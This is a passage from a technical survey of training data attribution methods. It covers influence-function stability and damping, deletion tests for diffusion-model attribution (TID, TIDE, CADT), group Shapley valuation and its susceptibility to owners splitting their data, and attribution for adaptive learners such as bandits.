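The scheme relies on an assumption about how fast the Taylor terms shrink, which Gunn calls stability. The size of the order-r terms, defined as the square root of their summed squares, must be at most α(B)/B^r for every positive B, where the function α depends on the training procedure and the question asked. The forecast for m deletions then has an error of at most ε × α(4√m), and more computation makes ε smaller. This bound is finite only if the terms shrink by a factor of roughly 4√m with each order, which is 5.7 for two deletions and 40 for a hundred.

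The two identical points don't meet this condition. Even with least squares solved exactly and the series computed perfectly, each term is only 10% smaller than the one before. The series therefore approaches the true effect of 20 slowly. It gives 2 at first order, 3.8 at second and 5.4 at third, and takes 22 orders to come within 10%. So tightly coupled groups, the reason for going beyond additivity, can also be the hardest cases for a Taylor series.

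The guarantee also requires many training runs, about 62,000 for an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure with the constants in Gunn's proof. Gunn used 500 in the main demonstration, which trained microgpt, a tiny language model, on a list of names. Gunn forecast how the loss on the name "max" would change without the 18 names that contain an "x". The second- and third-order forecasts were more accurate than the first-order one, and the Taylor terms shrank fast enough for small numbers of deletions. Gunn describes these experiments as "extremely minimal" and didn't test how stability changes with the size of the model or dataset. The forecasts are for a model retrained with the same seed and data order, so they leave out the run-to-run noise that a company's next training run would add.

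### The analyst's own settings

In neural networks, the matrix H determined by the data and model usually has no inverse, so analysts add a small constant λ to its diagonal and compute (H + λI)⁻¹ instead. This damping is separate from any penalty used in training, and it changes only the scores, not the model.

The damping term λ can change how training examples rank. Suppose example P affects a prediction along a direction where the loss has curvature 1, and example Q along a direction where it has curvature 0.001. Let their scores be 1/(1 + λ) and 0.005/(0.001 + λ). When λ is 0.0001, P scores 1.0 and Q scores 4.5. When λ is 0.01, P scores 0.99 and Q scores 0.45, so their ranking reverses even though the data and the model are the same.

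In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences for several attribution methods on handwritten digits, photographs in two classes, and text. They retrained 50 models on random subsets, added up the scores of the examples in each subset, and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the models' outputs. For one version of influence functions, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the correlation.

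The best settings differed between datasets and models, and the best value of one setting depended on the others. With little damping, TRAK did badly on lightly compressed gradients, but with more damping, light compression gave the best results. Scores from the checkpoint at the fifth pass through the data were the most accurate for the digits but poor for the photographs.

Searching for good settings normally means retraining many models, which is the expense that influence functions are supposed to avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a rule for λ that needs only the trained model. With F as an approximation to H, they define

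t_k = ∇f · (F + λI)^(−k) F ∇f

and choose the λ at which t₂/√(t₁t₃), averaged over some test cases, is closest to 0.5. The ratio always lies between 0 and 1. In six combinations of dataset, model and compression, the rule generally did much better than no damping and often came close to the best λ. The threshold of 0.5 is an empirical choice, though 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

An auditor comparing scores from March and June should therefore use the same λ, compression and stage of training for both, or the settings alone could account for the difference. Even a well-tuned λ may be less reliable for questions about a group, because the accuracy measure that Wang and colleagues used adds up individual scores and tests them on random subsets, which favours settings that work for random deletions. Hu and colleagues question such additive measures because a method can do well on them and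 still miss the effect of removing a cluster of similar examples.

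## Image generators and foundation models: removal tests and group scores

Koh and colleagues could test thousands of removals because a logistic regression takes little time to retrain. An image generator takes far longer, so researchers who work with larger models usually check an attribution method's ranking with a few big removals. They delete the highest-ranked training examples, retrain the model, and compare the change in its behaviour with the change after a random deletion.

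### Deleting training images and generating again

The image generators in these tests are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until a picture remains. Two diffusion models trained on similar data tend to turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture. So if a model trained without certain images turns that noise into a different picture, those images probably mattered to the original picture.

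In September 2026, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* used this regularity to test two new methods, TID and TIDE. TID estimates how much the removal of a training image would change the model's denoising near a given picture. Like an influence function, it is a first-order estimate based on gradients. TIDE is a small network that learns to reproduce TID's rankings from the generator's internal activations, which lets it rank the training images in milliseconds. The test has four steps:

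1. Train a generator on the full dataset and generate 20 pictures.
2. Rank all the training images for each picture and take the top 2%. Delete all 20 of these sets together.
3. Retrain from scratch with the same settings and the same random seed.
4. Generate the 20 pictures again from the same starting noise and measure how similar each is to its original.

A control run deletes random training images instead. The main result is an AUC, the probability that a picture from the control run stayed closer to its original than a picture from the attribution run. An AUC of 0.5 means the method did no better than random deletion, and 1 means every control picture stayed closer to its original than every attribution picture. The table gives the results on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, averaged over four similarity measures and six seeds.

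| Ranking method | AUC | Change in similarity | Training images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 by definition | about −2% to −3% | 33% |
| CLIP (visual resemblance) | 0.613 | −5.6% | 26% |
| DAS (compressed gradients) | 0.762 | −11.9% | 28% |
| TID | 0.835 | −15.8% | 31% |
| TIDE | 0.858 | −16.3% | 32% |
| MUCS (unlearning the picture) | 0.870 | −16.3% | 31% |

Removing a random third of the training images changed the generated images by only 2 to 3% across CIFAR-10 and the study's other two datasets. Removing a similar number of images chosen by TID, TIDE or MUCS changed them at least five times as much. The AUCs of these three methods have standard errors between 0.013 and 0.027, so their order is uncertain. TID had the highest AUC on the other two datasets, with 0.889 on paintings and 0.783 on captioned photographs.

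CLIP's weak result is useful to an auditor because its lists look convincing. For a generated picture of a skateboarder, every method in the study ranked skateboarding scenes highest. A list of similar-looking images is therefore poor evidence that those images shaped the picture.

### Budgets and controls

The study also varied the budget, which is the share of training images that TIDE could select for each picture. The last column below shows calculated values for a control that draws a separate random set for each of the 20 pictures. At a 2% budget, the calculated value is 33%, which matches the measured figure.

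| Budget per picture | AUC of TIDE | Share of the dataset deleted by the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.784 | 18% |
| 2% | 0.858 | 33% |
| 3% | 0.910 | 46% |
| 5% | 0.938 | 64% |

Even the smallest of these budgets could remove nearly a fifth of the data. The paper suggests the slower rise after 3% may mean influence doesn't extend much further down the ranking. Another explanation is that an AUC can't exceed 1, so the gains have to shrink as it gets close.

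The random control deleted more images than any of the methods because random sets overlap less than chosen ones, although the paper describes the control as equal in size. This makes it slightly harder for the methods to outperform random deletion, which strengthens the result. Differences in overlap also complicate comparisons between methods. On the paintings, CLIP's lists overlapped so much that it deleted only 21% of the data, compared with 29% for TID, which may explain part of the difference in their scores.

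A bigger limitation is that the study removes all 20 sets at once. At a budget of 2%, TID selects 1,000 images for each picture, but the model is retrained without more than 15,000. Each picture therefore changes partly because of images selected for the other 19. The study doesn't include a run that removes only the other 19 sets, which would show how much of the change was specific to the picture's own set.

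TID's scores also have no sign, because the method squares its estimate of the change in denoising. A training image that pushed the generator towards a picture can therefore score as highly as one that pushed it away. Sign stability is meaningless for these scores, and an auditor can't use them to separate helpful images from harmful ones.

The leverage correction, which mattered a lot in the regression examples, made almost no difference here. Correcting each image's score for its residual and leverage changed TID's AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.835 to 0.838. This small change doesn't show that interactions between images were small, because the correction adjusts each image's score separately, while the test deletes thousands of images together.

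### Deleting a style of painting

*Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method called CADT that traces one feature of a generated picture, such as its style, to training images. CADT runs the generator twice on the same noisy image, once with the style as an input and once with a reference input in its place. It records how the internal activations differ between the two runs at each stage of denoising. A training image gets a high score if its record resembles that of the generated picture.

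Most of the tests of CADT check only whether the top-ranked images have the right label. On a collection of ukiyo-e prints and post-impressionist paintings, all of CADT's top 50 images had the same style as the generated picture. With only two styles, random choice would get half of them right, and TRAK's top-ranked image had the right style 98.5% of the time. CADT's perfect score shows that it recognises style, but an image can share a picture's style without having influenced it.

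Zhang and colleagues therefore ran two deletion experiments on the same two styles. In the first they deleted all the images of one style, retrained, and measured the model's denoising error on held-out images. For comparison, they deleted the same number of images at random from both styles. Their measure is a difference between two differences:

(error after style deletion − error after random deletion, on the deleted style) − (the same difference, on the other style)

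A positive result means that deleting images from a style did more damage to that style than having less data would do by itself. The result was 0.00127 for ukiyo-e and 0.00146 for post-impressionism. The paper doesn't give the typical denoising error, so it is hard to judge whether these effects are large. It also points out that the experiment doesn't test an attribution ranking, since the style labels alone determined which images to delete.

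The second experiment did test the ranking. Zhang and colleagues deleted the images with the highest CADT scores, retrained several times, and compared the results with models retrained after random deletions. They report that the CADT deletions changed the models more and did so more consistently, but they show this only in a figure and don't give an effect size or the share of images deleted.

The random control may also have been too easy to beat. It kept the two styles in balance, while nearly all of CADT's top images for a given picture share that picture's style. Deleting them would shift the balance, which alone could move the models in a consistent direction. A fairer control would delete random images of the same style.

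### The named set and its members

Passing a removal test shows that a set of examples mattered jointly, but gives little information about any single member. Suppose a method selects 1,000 training images as influences on a generated picture, and 200 near-copies of one photograph account for the whole effect. Deleting all 1,000 changes the picture, so the method passes, although 800 of the images contributed nothing. Deleting any one near-copy has almost no effect, so, as with influence functions, individual scores may not add up to the effect of the group.

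A failed test also does not prove that a ranking is wrong. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a concept is common, a reduced dataset may still contain enough examples to teach it, so the output barely changes until the number of examples falls below a threshold. A method could correctly identify 500 images that taught a generator the ukiyo-e style and still fail the test because another 2,000 images taught it the same style.

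Passing a removal test also doesn't show whether the scores would hold if the data changed again. Checking this would require scoring the remaining images again on the retrained model and comparing the two rankings. The September study trained generators on about two thirds of each dataset, so the models needed for this comparison already existed, but the study doesn't report one. TIDE itself would first have to be retrained, because each version works only for the model and dataset it was trained on. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 3.8 hours on a single processor.

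Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far CADT's scores can move when the training images change. The bound assumes that the generator and its activations stay fixed, so it leaves out the effects of retraining. It also applies only if a matrix summarising the training set changes by less than a constant, which they set to 0.01 times the number of images. Removing a random tenth of the images changes the matrix by at least about 0.1 times that number, so the bound covers random removals of about 1% at most.

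### Single tasks and the mechanisms behind them

If single examples are too interchangeable to have reliable values, an auditor might do better to value groups of examples. *From Behavior to Provenance*, also from October 2026, tested this on its tabular foundation model, which makes predictions from tables of data. A program generates the synthetic training tasks, so it can record which mechanisms went into each one, such as missing values, hidden common causes, or a misleading shortcut feature that happens to predict the label.

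The study scored each of a fixed set of 5,000 tasks by its contribution to the model's performance on 22 real datasets. It measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between task rankings from different seeds and checkpoints. To rank the mechanisms, it rescaled each set of scores so that their absolute values summed to 1, then averaged the scores of all tasks with a given mechanism. It compared these rankings in the same way.

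The first two columns of the table give the stability scores. The third shows how much more performance fell after deleting the 10% of tasks ranked highest than after deleting a random 10%. The fourth gives the same comparison among shortcut tasks only, using a test with misleading shortcuts. The last shows how much more common shortcut tasks were in the top 5% of the ranking than in the whole set.

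| Method | Stability of tasks | Stability of mechanisms | Extra loss, all tasks | Extra loss, shortcut tasks | Shortcut tasks in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 1.60 times |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 1.81 times |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.10 times |
| Similarity of representations | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.005 | −0.002 | 1.00 times |

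Unlike the three gradient-based methods, the last one ignores training altogether and compares how the finished model represents two tasks.

Scores were more stable for mechanisms than for tasks with every method, but the gain was only 0.02 to 0.06. If the noise were independent across tasks, averaging over hundreds of them should remove nearly all of it. The small gain suggests either that a new seed moves the scores of related tasks together, or that some mechanisms have such similar averages that a little noise reorders them. A correlation over a few mechanisms is also coarse, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers it from 1 to 0.9.

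These figures come from repeated scoring of a fixed set of tasks, so they are baselines for run-to-run noise, not evidence about dataset changes.

TracIn and influence functions were both fairly stable but ranked the shortcut tasks differently. TracIn put more of them near the top, but deleting the ones that influence functions ranked highest did more damage. The similarity method had a stability of 0.70, yet deleting its top tasks did less damage than deleting random ones.

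The evidence from deletions is strongest for influence functions. Deleting the 5% of tasks they ranked highest lowered the model's score (an AUC for its predictions) by 0.013, while random deletions lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs. Deleting the bottom 5% raised the score by 0.003. Deleting the top 10% lowered it by 0.012, no more than deleting the top 5% did, so the second 5% either added nothing or had an effect too small to distinguish from noise. The gaps of 0.001 and 0.002 for TRAK and TracIn are well within that noise.

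The comparison among shortcut tasks provides a kind of control that the painting experiment lacked. Both the chosen and the random tasks contain shortcuts, so the extra loss can't come just from deleting more tasks of that type. The study found no such clear separation for some of the other mechanisms.

### When a group's value depends on how others are grouped

Each mechanism's score is the average of its members' scores. Another common approach treats each group as a single player and computes Shapley values for the groups. This takes much less computation, because ten data owners have only 1,024 possible combinations, however many records they hold. It also suits payments, since contracts are with owners. But *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a group's value can change when other owners reorganise, even if every training example stays the same.

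Suppose three patient records are equally useful. A model scores 6 points above guessing when trained on any one of them, 8 when trained on any two, and 9 when trained on all three. Clinic X owns one record and clinic Y owns two.

When the clinics are the players, there are two possible orderings. X contributes 6 if it comes first and 9 − 8 = 1 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 3.5. Y contributes 8 if it comes first and 9 − 6 = 3 if it comes second, so its value is 5.5.

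Now Y splits into two companies with one record each. There are three interchangeable players, and each has a value of 3.

| | X's record | Y's two records |
|---|---|---|
| Y as one company | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Y as two companies | 3 | 6 |

Y has gained half a point at X's expense by filling in some forms. Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. They prove that splitting raises a group's expected total whenever the learning curve satisfies a condition on its third differences:

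U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

Here U(s) is the expected utility of s examples. In words, the gains from extra data shrink, but by less each time. In the example the gains are 6, 2 and 1, so they shrink by 4 and then by 1. The left side is 9 − 24 + 18 − 0 = 3, and X loses a sixth of it.

Many learning curves have this shape, but not all. If one record were useless, two gave 6 points and three gave 9, the condition would fail. Y would be worth 7.5 as one company and 6 as two, so owners would gain by merging instead of splitting.

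Lee and colleagues' paper, Faithful Group Shapley, fixes this by adding up the Shapley values of a group's individual members. Y then gets 3 + 3 = 6, no matter how anyone registers their companies. To group versions of the usual Shapley conditions, they add the condition that a group's value must not depend on how the other examples are grouped. They prove that summing the members' values is the only method that satisfies all of these conditions.

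This brings back the computation needed to value individual examples, which grouping was supposed to avoid. Lee and colleagues reduce it by estimating the sum directly. Their method starts from the group's proportional share of the total utility. Then, for larger subset sizes, it estimates how much utility changes when a member of the group replaces an outsider in a subset with a typical mix of the two. In the clinic example, such a swap changes nothing, so Y gets its share of two thirds, or 6 points. For groups that make up a fixed fraction of the data, the number of training runs grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. If every member's value is estimated separately and then added up, the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of examples.

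They also tested both kinds of group value on an image generator. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the logos of four brands, with 30 images of each, and divided credit for newly generated logos among the brands. When they split Google's and Sprite's images into two groups per brand, the ordinary method gave both brands a larger share of the credit. Both even received more credit than Vodafone when the prompt asked for a Vodafone logo. In a second test, they grouped 442 diabetes patients in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. Depending on the grouping, the ordinary method ranked the young, the middle-aged or the old patients first, while Faithful Group Shapley always ranked the young first.

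Apart from estimation error, the new method is stable in these tests by definition, because it scores a group by summing its members' individual values, which don't depend on how the data are grouped. The real finding is that the ordinary method is unstable. This matters to auditors because two reports on the same model and data could name different age groups as the most valuable just because one analyst also divided the patients by sex.

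Under Faithful Group Shapley, a group's value can still change when the data themselves change. If a third clinic adds a fourth equivalent record and raises the total to 9.5, each record is worth 2.375 and Y's value falls from 6 to 4.75. An owner can also gain by copying someone else's valuable records, which Lee and colleagues describe as an open problem.

The effect of removing the group is again separate from the group's value. If Y withdrew both records, the model's score would drop from 9 points to 6, a loss equal to half of Y's value. This drop is the same however the data are grouped.

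### When a model affects its own training data

All of these tests delete some examples and leave the rest of the training data unchanged. This is reasonable for a collection of paintings, but some models, such as language models in reinforcement learning, influence the data they learn from next. A shop's recommendation system does too, because it learns from clicks on the products it recommended. If such a model hadn't learned from a particular example, it would have behaved differently and collected different data afterwards.

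Rege's *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes two questions that have the same answer when the dataset is fixed. Replay keeps the log of later data and measures how the model would have turned out if it had gone through the same log without learning from the example. Intervention keeps only the events up to that example and lets the altered model collect new data from there. An auditor who deletes one customer's clicks from a company's log and retrains the model is running a replay.

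The two answers can be opposite. Rege uses a two-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options and sees only the reward from the one it chose. Option A always gives a reward, and option B gives one half the time. The learner begins by choosing A with probability 0.5. When an option gives a reward, the learner raises its log-odds of choosing that option by η divided by the probability it had assigned to it, where η is the learning rate, set here to 1.

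In the first round, the learner chooses A and receives a reward, which raises the probability of choosing A to 0.88. In the second round, it happens to choose B and is rewarded again. Because B was unlikely, the rule makes a large correction, and the probability of A falls to 0.002. The table compares this outcome with the outcome if the learner ignores the first reward.

| | Learns from the first payoff | Ignores it |
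|---|---|---|
| Probability of A at the end, replaying the log | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| Average probability of A at the end, with a new second round | 0.90 | 0.60 |

By replay, the first payoff did harm, since the learner ends up further from the better option. By intervention it helped a great deal, because a learner that has learned from it usually chooses A again and rarely meets the damaging second round. Rege proves a stronger result, that the signs can differ even after averaging the replay over all the logs that the original learner might have collected. (Rege's own explanation involves a choice that pays nothing, but under the stated update rule such a choice leaves the learner unchanged.)

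For a small change in how much the learner takes from an example, the two quantities are related by

intervention effect = average replay effect + Σ (change in the probability of a future) × (final performance in that future)

The sum runs over every possible sequence of later data. If the learner can't affect its later data, the probabilities of these sequences don't change and the sum is zero. Otherwise, a replay leaves the sum out, and more replays don't help because they don't show how the environment reacts to a changed learner. Rege proves that two environments can have different intervention effects even when every future has the same original probability in both and the altered learner would do equally well in both in any given future.

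Logs are enough if the learner affects later data only through its own choices and the auditor knows the probabilities behind those choices. The auditor can then weight each recorded future by the probability that the altered learner would have produced it, divided by the probability that the original learner would have. In the example, logs in which A comes second get a weight of 0.50/0.88, or about 0.57, and logs in which B comes second get 0.50/0.12, or about 4.2. The weighted average recovers the figure of 0.60. Over many rounds the ratios multiply, so a few unusual logs can dominate the estimate. The method also requires the original learner to have had some chance of producing every future that the altered one could. It fails if the learner changes which cases it meets in some unknown way, for example if bad recommendations drive certain customers away.

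The gap between the two effects shrinks when learning is slow. Rege shows that the gap is at most proportional to η² when η is small and the learner never becomes nearly certain of its choice. With η at 0.1, replaying the same log gives a final probability of 0.49 with the first payoff and 0.45 without it, so the payoff helped under replay as well as under intervention.

Between these extremes, an auditor could let the later data respond to the altered learner for a limited number of rounds, then keep data collection as it originally was. Rege derives a bound on the error. The bound depends on how strongly the change carries through later updates, how sensitive the later data are to the learner, and how much final performance varies across possible futures.
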